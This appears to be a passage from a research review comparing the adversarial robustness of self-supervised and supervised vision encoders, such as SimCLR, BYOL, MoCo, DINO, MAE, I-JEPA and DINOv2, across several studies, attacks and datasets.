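| Encoder | FGSM, Gupta and colleagues | FGSM, Çağatan and colleagues | 40-step PGD, Gupta and colleagues | 40-step PGD, Çağatan and colleagues |
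|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 38.8% | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 24.3% | 24.3% | 10.9% | 26.8% |
| SwAV ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 26.7% |
| BYOL ResNet-50 | 39.4% | 39.4% | 32.6% | 39.8% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | 46.7% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 45.1% |
| DINO ViT-B | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 57.9% |

All scores in the table are for a budget of 0.25/255. The two studies' FGSM scores match to the second decimal for the two ViTs and are within 1.4 points for the ResNets. At 1/255 they agree even more closely. So the two groups almost certainly attacked the same networks, or nearly the same ones. The studies reach different conclusions because one averaged these scores with dozens of others.

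Gupta and colleagues' version of PGD cut SimCLR's accuracy to 10.9%, while Çağatan and colleagues' version left it at 26.8%, higher than under single-step FGSM. The same anomaly occurs with six of Çağatan and colleagues' seven self-supervised ResNets. A test may be unreliable if a one-step attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does. Here the attack is probably at fault, since a better-tuned PGD found adversarial images that their version missed.

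The supplement's list of settings omits the step size. A step much larger than the budget would explain the pattern, because each pixel value would jump between its two limits without settling on a value in between. It would also explain why the problem disappears at 1/255, where Çağatan and colleagues' PGD was slightly stronger than Gupta and colleagues'.

The weak PGD attack also favoured the self-supervised encoders. It was much more effective than FGSM on only one of the eight networks, the supervised ResNet-50. The supervised network led SimCLR by 17 points under Gupta and colleagues' PGD, but by only 9 under the weaker version.

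The CIFAR-10 results show even more clearly how a score can mislead. Çağatan and colleagues added linear CIFAR-10 classifiers to their ImageNet encoders and ran FGSM at budgets of 0.25/255 and 1/255. Barlow Twins' accuracy under attack rose from 33.0% at the smaller budget to 53.8% at the larger one. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. Accuracy rose for all seven self-supervised encoders, while the supervised network's fell from 42.8% to 29.7%. PGD at 1/255 reduced all eight to essentially zero, so the higher FGSM scores arose because FGSM missed adversarial examples within the budget, but the averages still include those scores.

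### Robustness also varies within one objective

If the pretraining objective determined robustness, encoders trained with the same objective should be similarly robust. MoCo is a useful test of this because its three versions all use a contrastive loss and a slowly updated second encoder.

| Version | Main changes | Clean | Per-image mean | Universal mean | Overall relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
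| MoCo v1 | Stored queue of negative examples | 60.6% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 71% |
| MoCo v2 | Multi-layer projection head, stronger augmentation | 67.7% | 24.6% | 41.2% | 52% |
| MoCo v3 | No queue, added prediction head, larger batches | 74.6% | 34.1% | 47.8% | 46% |

The relative drop is 25 points smaller for MoCo v3 than for MoCo v1, while the eight ResNets in the main comparison span 11 points. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, is also the most robust of the eight by these averages, and DINO, which isn't contrastive, is among the weakest. Çağatan and colleagues use both results to reject the idea that robustness divides simply between contrastive and non-contrastive methods.

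They attribute MoCo v3's result to its prediction head and to momentum, the slow update of the second encoder. Momentum is hard to accept as an explanation because, by their own account, MoCo had it from the start, and DINO has it too. The prediction head is a better candidate because BYOL also has one, but MoCo v3 changed its batch size and augmentations at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the head's effect.

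Augmentation alone can greatly affect robustness. BYOL's developers released versions trained with fewer augmentations or smaller batches, and Çağatan and colleagues also attacked these.

| BYOL version | Clean | FGSM, 0.25/255 | Per-image mean | Universal mean | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 39.4% | 32.9% | 45.8% | 0.5% |
| Batch size 512 | 72.1% | 37.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% | 0.8% |
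| Batch size 128 | 69.7% | 35.3% | 30.1% | 41.4% | 1.1% |
| Only cropping and colour changes | 69.2% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| No colour changes | 63.8% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 34.6% | 0.6% |

BYOL scores 16 points lower under FGSM when it is trained without colour changes. This difference is slightly larger than the gap between standard BYOL and SimCLR, so an apparent effect of the objective could come from the augmentations. Çağatan and colleagues judged that augmentation had a limited effect on per-image attacks, partly because they give the relative drop without colour changes as 60%, but their accuracy figures imply 64%, compared with 56% for standard BYOL. Under PGD at 1/255, the differences disappear, and standard BYOL has the lowest score of the five.

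Longer training made less difference. SwAV's relative drop under per-image attacks shrank from 66% at 100 epochs to 63% at 800, and MoCo v3's shrank from 56% at 100 epochs to 54% at 1,000.

Which of two objectives gives the more robust encoder can depend on the architecture. On a ResNet-50, MoCo v3 had a smaller overall drop than DINO (46% against 55%). On a ViT of about the same size, DINO had the smaller drop (46% against 61%), as it did on the larger ViT-B (42% against 51%). But this part of the study had no supervised ViT, so it can't show whether self-supervision makes a transformer more robust. Some of the universal attacks also gave strange results on transformers. One of them, ASV, reduced every ViT's accuracy to exactly 0.10%, which is chance on ImageNet, while the two ResNets in the same comparison stayed above 67%. Others had almost no effect on any of the ViTs, so averaging these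 scores is a poor way to compare the two architectures.

### Fine-tuning changes the order

*Battle of the Backbones* covered more architectures with fewer attacks. Goldblum and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on the ImageNet test set with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 and a step size of one fifth of the budget. The table gives all their results. In it, ImageNet-21k is a larger labelled set that contains the usual ImageNet, and MiDaS is a network trained to estimate depth. SwinV2 is a newer transformer, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.

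| Architecture | Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 80.4% | 28.8% | 13.3% |
| ResNet-50 | VICReg | 78.8% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 79.1% | 35.8% | 20.8% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 80.6% | 32.8% | 18.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Supervised | 81.9% | 44.2% | 32.4% |
| ViT-Small | Supervised | 78.8% | 21.2% | 6.4% |
| ViT-Small | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 81.4% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
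| ViT-Small | MoCo v3 | 79.7% | 48.6% | 32.2% |
| ViT-Small | DINO | 81.3% | 47.9% | 30.0% |
| ViT-Base | Supervised | 79.2% | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| ViT-Base | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 84.5% | 23.0% | 6.9% |
| ViT-Base | MoCo v3 | 82.9% | 55.4% | 39.5% |
| ViT-Base | DINO | 83.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| ViT-Base | MAE | 83.4% | 50.9% | 31.7% |
| ViT-Base | CLIP | 85.2% | 47.9% | 28.4% |
| SwinV2-Tiny | Supervised | 81.8% | 40.9% | 23.2% |
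| SwinV2-Tiny | MiDaS | 82.6% | 41.4% | 25.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Supervised | 82.1% | 49.7% | 31.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Supervised | 83.9% | 55.3% | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 85.9% | 53.8% | 34.1% |

For each architecture where the table includes both kinds of encoder, every self-supervised encoder is more robust than every supervised one. The margin at 1/255 is 7 to 8 points for ResNet-50 and at least 23 points for the ViTs.

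This study's results closely match those of Gupta and colleagues for the supervised ViT-B at 1/255 (27.1% and 27.5%) but differ for the self-supervised models. MoCo v3 kept 55.4% in one study and 2.4% in the other.

*Battle of the Backbones* probably fine-tuned MoCo v3's ViT-B, because it reports a clean ImageNet accuracy of 82.9%, whereas a linear classifier on the frozen encoder reaches 76.7%. If so, its result would mean that self-supervised pretraining is a better starting point for supervised training, not that the self-supervised features themselves resist attack.

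Çağatan and colleagues saw a similar reversal within a single study. With linear classifiers trained for CIFAR-10 on eight frozen encoders, the supervised network was the most accurate under FGSM at 0.25/255 (42.8%) and SwAV the least (19.4%). After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, SwAV was the most accurate (79.9%) and the supervised network the least (62.3%). On CIFAR-100, the supervised network fell only from first to third. FGSM is a single-step attack, so these scores overstate accuracy under a stronger attack.

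Across all per-image attacks, a frozen encoder's relative drop on ImageNet predicted its drop on nine other datasets well, with a rank correlation of 0.79. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.12. For universal perturbations, it stayed high, at 0.88.

The training recipe matters as well. The supervised ResNet-50 in *Battle of the Backbones* retained 28.8% accuracy at 1/255, while those in the other two studies fell below 1% under PGD. All three were trained on ImageNet labels, but the first has a clean accuracy of 80.4% and the others about 76%, which suggests a newer training recipe. The 28-point gap between these supervised networks is far larger than the gap between supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50s in any of the three studies. The supervised ConvNeXt-Base also came within 0.2 points of the best self-supervised encoder at 1/255.

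Weak attacks could account for part of the gap, since Goldblum and colleagues used only PGD. In Gupta and colleagues' ImageNet tests, accuracy was up to 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD at the same budget. Some modern training recipes may also cause gradient masking, which a test with only one gradient attack can't detect.

### Other tasks

On the nine other classification datasets, with frozen encoders, all seven self-supervised networks had higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised one. Their averages ranged from 32.4% for SwAV to 40.3% for MoCo v3, while the supervised network averaged 31.2%. Part of this lead comes from clean accuracy, since the supervised network's features transferred less well than those of most self-supervised networks. SwAV and the supervised network both lost 60% of their clean accuracy under attack.

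The advantage mostly disappears in segmentation, where a system labels every pixel. Çağatan and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions under seven attacks. On the Pascal VOC dataset with frozen encoders, this overlap fell by 78% for the supervised network and by 73% to 76% for the self-supervised ones. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it fell least for the supervised network (74%) and most for BYOL (84%). The researchers suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation head, which would explain why the encoder makes little difference.

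Object detection gave mixed results. On the INRIA Person dataset with frozen encoders, the supervised network lost 79% of its clean score under attack, and the self-supervised ones lost between 75% and 85%. When the encoders were trained with the detector, the supervised one did worst, losing 89%. It also did worst on the larger COCO dataset, losing 67% compared with 50% to 60% for the self-supervised ones. But SimCLR scored only 12.8 under attack on COCO, against 12.3 for the supervised network, and its smaller relative loss came mostly from a lower clean score.

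### Does spreading embeddings evenly make an encoder weaker?

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for the weakness of contrastive encoders. It starts from a result by Wang and Isola, who showed in 2020 that with very many negative examples the contrastive loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

L ≈ −(1/τ) E[ f(x)·f(x⁺) ] + E[ log E[ exp( f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ ) ] ]

Here x⁺ is another view of the image x, and x⁻ is a different image. The first term pulls the embeddings of x and x⁺ together. The second is smallest when the embeddings of all images are spread evenly over a sphere, a property called uniformity.

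The argument then has three steps:

1. Without labels, the loss treats every other picture as a negative, including pictures of the same class. These false negatives push members of a class apart, so individual pictures spread out evenly instead of gathering by class.
2. Spread-out classes take up more of the sphere and leave narrower gaps between them.
3. A picture near the edge of its class needs only a small change in its embedding to cross the boundary, and a small change in the pixels can produce it.

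Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. With supervised contrastive learning, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance between images of the same class. With SimCLR, the ratio was 1.19.

They also tested the cause directly by removing suspected false negatives. During training, their method drops any negative whose embedding is too similar to the current image's, lowering the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 as the embeddings become more reliable. This raised SimCLR's accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, slightly above the 18.6% of the network trained with cross-entropy. False negatives therefore appear to cause some of the weakness on CIFAR-10, but the change closed only about half of the gap to supervised contrastive learning, which reached 24.3%.

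SwAV partly supports the explanation. It has no negative pairs but forces its clusters to be of equal size, which also spreads the embeddings out, and it was less robust than the supervised ResNet-50. This is evidence that uniformity is a cause and that false negatives are not the only one. The difference in relative drop between SimCLR and the supervised network was also larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 (15 points against 5), even though only about one in a thousand negatives is false on ImageNet, compared with about one in ten on CIFAR-10. This only hints that false negatives are not the sole cause, because the two tests used different budgets and the ImageNet networks were not matched.

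The explanation only partly fits BYOL. It predicts that an encoder trained without negatives should avoid the contrastive weakness, and BYOL does, but it doesn't explain why BYOL would beat a supervised network, whose training explicitly groups each class together. Supervised contrastive learning also did worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, although its loss is designed to produce compact classes. MoCo v3 and DINO fit the explanation even less well. On ResNet-50 under FGSM at 0.25/255, MoCo v3 did well (42.7%) despite using negatives, and DINO did badly (24.7%) without them.

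Çağatan and colleagues measured the distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 for all eight of their encoders and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. This weakens the second and third steps as a general explanation, but it doesn't overturn the matched experiment. The eight encoders were public checkpoints trained on ImageNet, and they differed in many ways, which could hide a real effect of class distance.

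They had more success with a measure of how much the linear classifier amplifies a change in direction:

D = mean( 1 − cos(l, l_adv) ) / mean( 1 − cos(f, f_adv) )

where f is the embedding, l is the list of class scores, and the subscript marks the attacked image. Together with a similar ratio for the size of the change, D accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in relative drop on three datasets with frozen encoders. After fine-tuning the figure was only 5% to 52%. Each fit used two predictors on eight encoders, and all of them used FGSM, so a good fit is weak evidence. It does raise the possibility that part of the measured difference between objectives comes from the classifier on top of the encoder.

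### What survives at 1/255

Frozen ResNet-50s lose almost all their accuracy under 40-step PGD on ImageNet. The highest accuracy in either study is 1.9%, which Gupta and colleagues report for BYOL. Çağatan and colleagues tested eight networks and found accuracies between 0.1% and 1.2%, with the supervised one at 0.3%. Some of the self-supervised networks were several times as accurate as the supervised one, but they still misclassified almost every image.

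Frozen ViTs did somewhat better, and the supervised encoder was the most robust of them. It kept 27.5%, compared with 14.1% and 8.4% for DINO in the two studies, and 2.4% and 1.1% for MoCo v3.

At this budget, self-supervised encoders show their clearest advantage on Caltech-101, an easier dataset with about a hundred object categories. With frozen ResNet-50s, MoCo v3 kept 14.8% accuracy under PGD, SimCLR 10.2% and the supervised network 1.2%. On CIFAR-10 and the aircraft and car datasets, every encoder fell below 1%.

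These ImageNet and Caltech figures are upper bounds, because Gupta and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ImageNet only at 0.25/255 and the other two studies did not use it. So are the highest scores, the 48% to 55% that self-supervised ViTs kept in *Battle of the Backbones*. The matched CIFAR networks were tested with AutoAttack at 1/255, and SimCLR scored 13.7% on CIFAR-10, close to the 10% expected from guessing. At 2/255, SimCLR fell to 4.3% and supervised contrastive learning to 11.5%.

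## Does reconstructing masked images make an encoder weaker?

Among the three studies just compared, masked image modelling featured mainly in *Battle of the Backbones*, where MAE was more robust than the supervised ViTs. A more closely matched test found the opposite, with MAE the least robust of five encoders. Two other masked methods, BEiT and PeCo, were about as robust as training on labels, so hiding patches by itself doesn't seem to weaken an encoder. The difference may depend on whether the encoder predicts pixels or codes, but the evidence for that is indirect.

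### Five encoders with one architecture

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested five ViT-B/16 encoders in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*. One was trained with labels, one with MoCo v3's contrastive loss, and three on masked images. Of those three, MAE predicts pixels, while BEiT and PeCo predict codes from a tokenizer. PeCo's developers designed its tokenizer to make the codes reflect more of a patch's meaning.

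All three masked methods used the same pretraining recipe for 800 epochs. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders on ImageNet labels for 100 epochs and attacked the resulting classifiers, running PGD for 20 steps.

| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
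| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Under PGD at 0.5/255, MAE was about 12 points less accurate than the supervised network, even though its clean accuracy was higher. Under AutoAttack the gap was only 4.5 points, but MAE was still last. The order of the other four depended more on the attack. PeCo was second under PGD at 0.5/255 and fourth under AutoAttack at the same budget, so these results don't show that PeCo's codes are better than BEiT's.

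At 1/255, AutoAttack left every model with 0.4% accuracy or less, close to chance. The pretraining target therefore made a measurable difference under AutoAttack only at 0.5/255, half the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

MAE also had the lowest score in all eight tests where Huang and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each value. Under AutoAttack with a length limit of 0.2, MAE scored 5.9%, the supervised network 13.7%, PeCo 15.9%, BEiT 19.2% and MoCo v3 20.9%. BEiT and PeCo did better than the supervised network here but slightly worse under AutoAttack at 0.5/255, so predicting codes has no consistent advantage or disadvantage compared with learning from labels.

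### The frequency explanation

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies carry broad shapes and areas of light and dark, while the medium and high frequencies carry textures, fine edges and noise. Huang and colleagues use this to explain MAE's weakness in four steps:

1. The pixels of a hidden patch include texture and noise as well as content, and MAE's loss counts errors in all of them. A tokenizer's code leaves out much of that detail.
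2. To lower its loss, MAE has to learn fine detail, so it comes to depend more on medium and high frequencies.
3. Standard attacks on natural images mostly produce medium- and high-frequency patterns.
4. These patterns disrupt the signals that MAE depends on, so the attack does more damage to MAE than to the other encoders.

The first step is less obvious than it looks. For a patch of N pixels, the squared error is the same whether one adds it up over pixels or over frequencies:

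Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² = (1/N) Σₖ |X̂ₖ − Xₖ|²

where X holds the patch's Fourier coefficients and X̂ those of the reconstruction. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a squared error on raw pixels gives fine detail little weight. But MAE normalises its targets by subtracting each patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the patch's average brightness, which is its lowest frequency, and amplifies faint detail in nearly flat patches. Normalisation makes the explanation more plausible, though the formula can't show how much detail the encoder learns.

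To test the second step, Huang and colleagues filtered random images from ImageNet's validation set, keeping only the frequencies within a certain radius of zero, and measured accuracy at different radii. MAE did worse on the filtered images than the supervised network and the other masked methods, so the fine-tuned MAE relies more on medium and high frequencies to recognise clean images. This doesn't show that attacks succeed by changing those frequencies. A more direct test would confine the perturbation to one frequency band at a time and compare how much accuracy each encoder loses, but the paper reports no such attack.

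They also made gradient maps by converting images to frequencies with the discrete cosine transform and computing how strongly the loss responded to a small change at each frequency. MAE's maps were brighter at medium and high frequencies than those of the other encoders. These maps are closer to what an attack exploits, because PGD follows the same gradients. However, any model that is easy to attack has large gradients somewhere, and the maps only show which frequencies they occur at, not whether the pixel targets caused them.

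*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides some independent support. It used linear probes on ViT-B/16 encoders to compare MoCo v3 with SimMIM, another masked method that predicts pixels. Random noise in narrow high-frequency bands reduced SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo v3's. Because the encoders were frozen, SimMIM's greater dependence on high frequencies must have come from pretraining.

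But Park and colleagues attribute this dependence to masked modelling in general, not to pixel targets. They add that BEiT and MAE behave consistently with SimMIM, although that remark comes from their analysis of attention patterns. If BEiT relied on fine detail as much as MAE does, the frequency explanation couldn't account for the gap between BEiT's 25.0% and MAE's 14.3% under PGD. Huang and colleagues' filtering test and maps suggest that BEiT relies on it less.

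### Fine-tuning as a rival explanation

Huang and colleagues also compared each layer's features on clean and attacked images. The three masked methods showed similar changes through most of the network. In the last three layers, MAE's features changed much more than those of BEiT and PeCo.

This pattern fits the frequency explanation poorly. Early layers usually handle texture and other fine detail, and Park and colleagues found that they are the most important layers in masked modelling. If MAE were weak because it is more sensitive to fine detail, one might expect a difference in those layers. A difference may still exist there but be too small to see until later layers amplify it.

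Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is responsible. Features for reconstructing pixels are a long way from what a classifier needs, so fine-tuning has to change MAE's last layers more. They also point to a difference in learning rates. Fine-tuning recipes for ViTs commonly give layer l of an L-layer network a learning rate of about

ηₗ = η · d^(L − l)

where d is below 1, so that early layers change less than late ones. According to Huang and colleagues, MAE often uses a larger d than BEiT and PeCo, which means larger updates to its pretrained layers. Part of MAE's weakness may therefore come from its fine-tuning settings, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the pixel targets.

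All the scores in the table come from fine-tuned networks, so none of them measures the pretrained encoder itself. Huang and colleagues tested fine-tuned networks because they considered pretrained models difficult to evaluate directly. Attacking the embedding, as Pulfer and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

PGD's perturbations are spread more evenly over the image for MAE than for the supervised network and MoCo v3, where they visibly concentrate on the object. The variance of the perturbation was 1.54 × 10⁻⁴ for MAE and between 1.66 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ for the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that MAE treats all parts of an image more alike. They found a similar uniformity in BEiT when they compared its patch vectors with its class token, so this uniformity probably doesn't explain why MAE is weaker than BEiT.

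### Pixels or codes was not the only difference

BEiT's tokenizer, unlike MAE, was trained on images outside ImageNet. PeCo trains its tokenizer with a perceptual loss, which compares images through the features of another trained network. BEiT and PeCo therefore both used a second model, which could have affected their robustness even if pixel targets do no harm. BEiT also masks a smaller share of each image than MAE does.

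Huang and colleagues came closest to isolating the target when they added a perceptual loss to MAE. A small pretrained ViT compares the original image x with the reconstruction x̂ at four of its layers:

L = L_pixel + Σₗ ‖fₗ(x) − fₗ(x̂)‖², for l = 3, 6, 9 and 12

where fₗ is the output of the small network's layer l. At 1/255, this raised MAE's accuracy from 1.9% to 9.3% under PGD and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 83.9%. The AutoAttack score is still very low, but it is higher than that of any of the five original encoders. AutoAttack scores also improved on two smaller datasets at 4/255, from 5.2% to 11.2% on textures and from 0.2% to 3.9% on birds.

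This is the best evidence that the pretraining target affects robustness, because the architecture and the masked task stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for the frequency explanation, because the encoder was still trained with the pixel loss and also learned from a second network's features. The paper doesn't report whether the new encoder relied less on high frequencies. Training MAE to predict blurred pixels would be a cleaner test, since it would remove fine detail from the target without adding a second network.

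Their proposed defence also gives evidence about the role of frequency. It selects one of 1,000 learned patterns based on each test image's features and adds it to the image's medium and high frequencies. The final prediction combines the class scores with and without the pattern. With this defence, MAE's accuracy at 1/255 rose to 69.3% under PGD and 15.9% under AutoAttack. When Huang and colleagues kept the patterns out of the high frequencies, accuracy under PGD was only 2.6%.

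That contrast suggests that high frequencies matter for the attack, but the defence isn't specific to MAE's weakness, since it raised the supervised network's AutoAttack accuracy from 0.1% to 11.9% and BEiT's only from 0.0% to 5.7%. The gap of more than 50 points between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy suggests gradient masking. In the default version, the attacker's gradient can't pass through the step that chooses a pattern. When the researchers made that step differentiable, PGD accuracy fell to 53.8% and AutoAttack accuracy to 14.0%. They took the remaining accuracy as proof that masking wasn't responsible, but the 15-point fall under PGD suggests that masking accounted for part of the effect.

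Masked reconstruction can also be part of adversarial training. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains an encoder to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones.

### Other studies rank MAE differently

Çağatan and colleagues report that MAE's robustness was neither consistently high nor consistently low. Their supplement gives scores for MAE and two other ViT-B encoders under the same attacks.

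| Encoder | Clean | FGSM, 1/255 | 40-step PGD, 1/255 | Mean of 18 per-image attacks | Relative drop, all 34 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.0% | 22.2% | 8.4% | 42.6% | 42% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 41.6% | 1.9% | 41.8% | 47% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 13.2% | 1.1% | 35.5% | 51% |

MAE's middle ranking is weak evidence about the effect of its objective. The DINO and MoCo v3 encoders were frozen, but this MAE was probably fine-tuned, since its clean accuracy matches that of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned MAE. Weak attacks also raise MAE's average. Its accuracy was 41.6% under single-step FGSM, nearly twice DINO's, but 1.9% under PGD with the same budget.

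The two studies report similar PGD scores. With 20 steps at 1/255, MAE's accuracy was 2.7% in Çağatan and colleagues' test and 1.9% in Huang and colleagues'. *Battle of the Backbones* used the same number of steps and the same perturbation size but reported 50.9% for an MAE with almost the same clean accuracy. For MoCo v3, it reported 55.4%, compared with 11.9% after Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning. The fine-tuned weights may have differed, but gaps this large suggest that the attack in *Battle of the Backbones* was much less effective. Its finding that MAE is more robust than a supervised ViT is therefore doubtful, as are its high scores for other self-supervised ViTs. It does agree with Huang and colleagues in ranking MoCo v3 above MAE.

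### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) take pixels out of the target altogether. The encoder sees part of an image, and a small predictor network estimates the embedding of a hidden part. *Social-JEPA* (2026) writes the loss as

L = ‖ p(f(x_c)) − sg(f(x_t)) ‖²

where x_c is the visible part, x_t the hidden part, f the encoder and p the predictor. The symbol sg means that training treats the target embedding as fixed when it computes the gradient. I-JEPA applied this idea to images in 2023, and V-JEPA extended it to video. According to *Human-JEPA* (2026), predicting embeddings avoids the low-level biases of reconstructing pixels or tokens.

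If MAE is weak because its targets are pixels, an I-JEPA encoder with the same architecture and training data should be more robust. But the I-JEPA loss alone doesn't limit how far an attack can move an embedding. *Social-JEPA* points out that when the prediction error is zero, any invertible linear transformation of the embeddings also gives zero loss. Such a transformation could stretch the directions in which a perturbation moves the embedding.

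No published study appears to have compared I-JEPA with MAE under a white-box attack, and V-JEPA and iBOT, which predicts learned features for hidden patches, seem to lack attack tests of their own. The nearest evidence comes from medical images. *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) attacked four frozen JEPA encoders fitted with small classifiers for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. The attacks, SPSA and the Boundary Attack, could query the model but had no access to its gradients. SPSA estimates a harmful direction from random trial changes, while the Boundary Attack starts from a large change that alters the prediction and then shrinks it.

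The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a condition above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Clean | SPSA | Boundary Attack | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | Chest X-rays | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| X-WIN | CT scans | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| RadJEPA | Chest X-rays | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
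| I-JEPA | ImageNet photographs | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Under the Boundary Attack, I-JEPA lost most of its advantage over guessing, while the three medical encoders barely changed. But this doesn't show that the medical encoders are robust. The attack used only 80 queries per image, far fewer than AutoAttack's Square Attack, and strong random noise did about as much damage to I-JEPA. The classifiers were also poor before the attack, so they had little accuracy to lose. A plain linear classifier on the same frozen I-JEPA encoder reached 0.75 on clean images.

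Mansur and colleagues also tested whether discrete codes make a frozen encoder more robust. They added a layer that matches each patch's features to the nearest of 128 learned vectors, and trained it only on clean images. I-JEPA's AUROC fell from 0.70 to an average of 0.55 across the two attacks and three ordinary image changes. This is limited evidence against codes as a defence, because the design adds the original features back to the matched vectors, so a perturbation can reach the classifier without passing through the codes. BEiT uses codes only as pretraining targets, so the result doesn't show whether they helped its encoder.

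## Is DINOv2 more robust than other encoders?

DINOv2 is more robust than almost any other encoder to masks, noise and unfamiliar artistic styles. But an attacker who has its weights can bring its accuracy close to zero with changes to the image that are hard to see. The same is true of the other encoders.

### Masks, corruptions and changes of style

The best evidence in DINOv2's favour comes from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which tested 36 models on ImageNet with six groups of changes. One randomly shifted hue, saturation, contrast or brightness. Two added semi-transparent geometric patterns to the image, and a fourth used objects from the COCO dataset. The last two were ImageNet-C, which contains corruptions such as noise and blur, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

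They measured the attack success rate, the share of a model's correctly classified images that it gets wrong after the change. The largest DINOv2 model, DINOv2-G, had the lowest average rate across the six groups, at 10.3%, and DINOv2-L's was slightly higher. A supervised ResNet-50's rate was nearly 50%.

The average was 27.9% for contrastive models, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised ones. These averages are weak evidence about the training objectives because the groups differ in other ways. The contrastive models were all trained on at least 400 million images, and the supervised ones on at most 14 million. The self-supervised group also includes PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose image encoder is a SigLIP network, although SigLIP is in the contrastive group. Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that the type of training had a limited effect.

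Model size mattered more. They fitted this formula to the 36 results:

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 log₁₀(training images)

The formula gives about 20% for DINOv2-G, twice the measured rate, so model size and the amount of training data don't fully explain its result. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute the difference to its carefully selected training images. DINOv2's training objective could also have helped, but two SigLIP models nearly matched its result with a different objective and an image encoder about a third as large.

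Zimmerli and colleagues describe their image changes as black-box attacks because the attacker can't see the model's weights or gradients. But they also chose the changes without using the model's outputs, either fixing them in advance or drawing them at random, and then averaged the results. A worst-case attacker would try many masks on each image and keep one that worked. If each of 20 masks fooled a model 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 88% of images. Real masks would fool the model on some of the same images, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 10%.

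The test is harder than a standard attack in that it sets no limit on how much the pixels may change. Six people took a ten-class version that used one of the masks and scored above 93% at every opacity, so the objects remained recognisable. DINOv2-B was among the models closest to human accuracy. At the highest opacity, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work.

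### A detector that partly withstood a white-box attack

One study did find DINOv2 harder to fool with gradient-based attacks. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images, each made up of a frozen encoder and a two-layer classifier. The attacks ran for 14 steps with a budget of 8/255 and differed in how much the attacker knew about the detector.

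| Attack | What the attacker has | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | The whole detector | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| SIAA | The encoder and a substitute classifier trained with text prompts | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| PGD-L | The encoder and one substitute layer | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Embedding attack | The encoder alone | 50% | 51% | 28% |

The figures are success rates on images the detector had classified correctly. SIAA, the study's own method, trains a substitute classifier to place real images near the embedding of a sentence such as "this image is real" and synthetic ones near the opposite sentence. PGD then moves each image towards the wrong sentence.

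DINOv2 was the most resistant encoder under every attack, but the detector built on it was still unusable under PGD. Its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.32, which is worse than random guessing.

Musso and colleagues offer two reasons for DINOv2's resistance. First, they argue that its objective makes the encoder learn the structure of objects, because it has separate losses for the whole image and for individual patches. Second, its register tokens, which are extra inputs that don't correspond to any patch, remove artefacts from the encoder's attention maps. Together, the objective and the tokens are supposed to smooth the loss and eliminate the sharp gradients that PGD follows.

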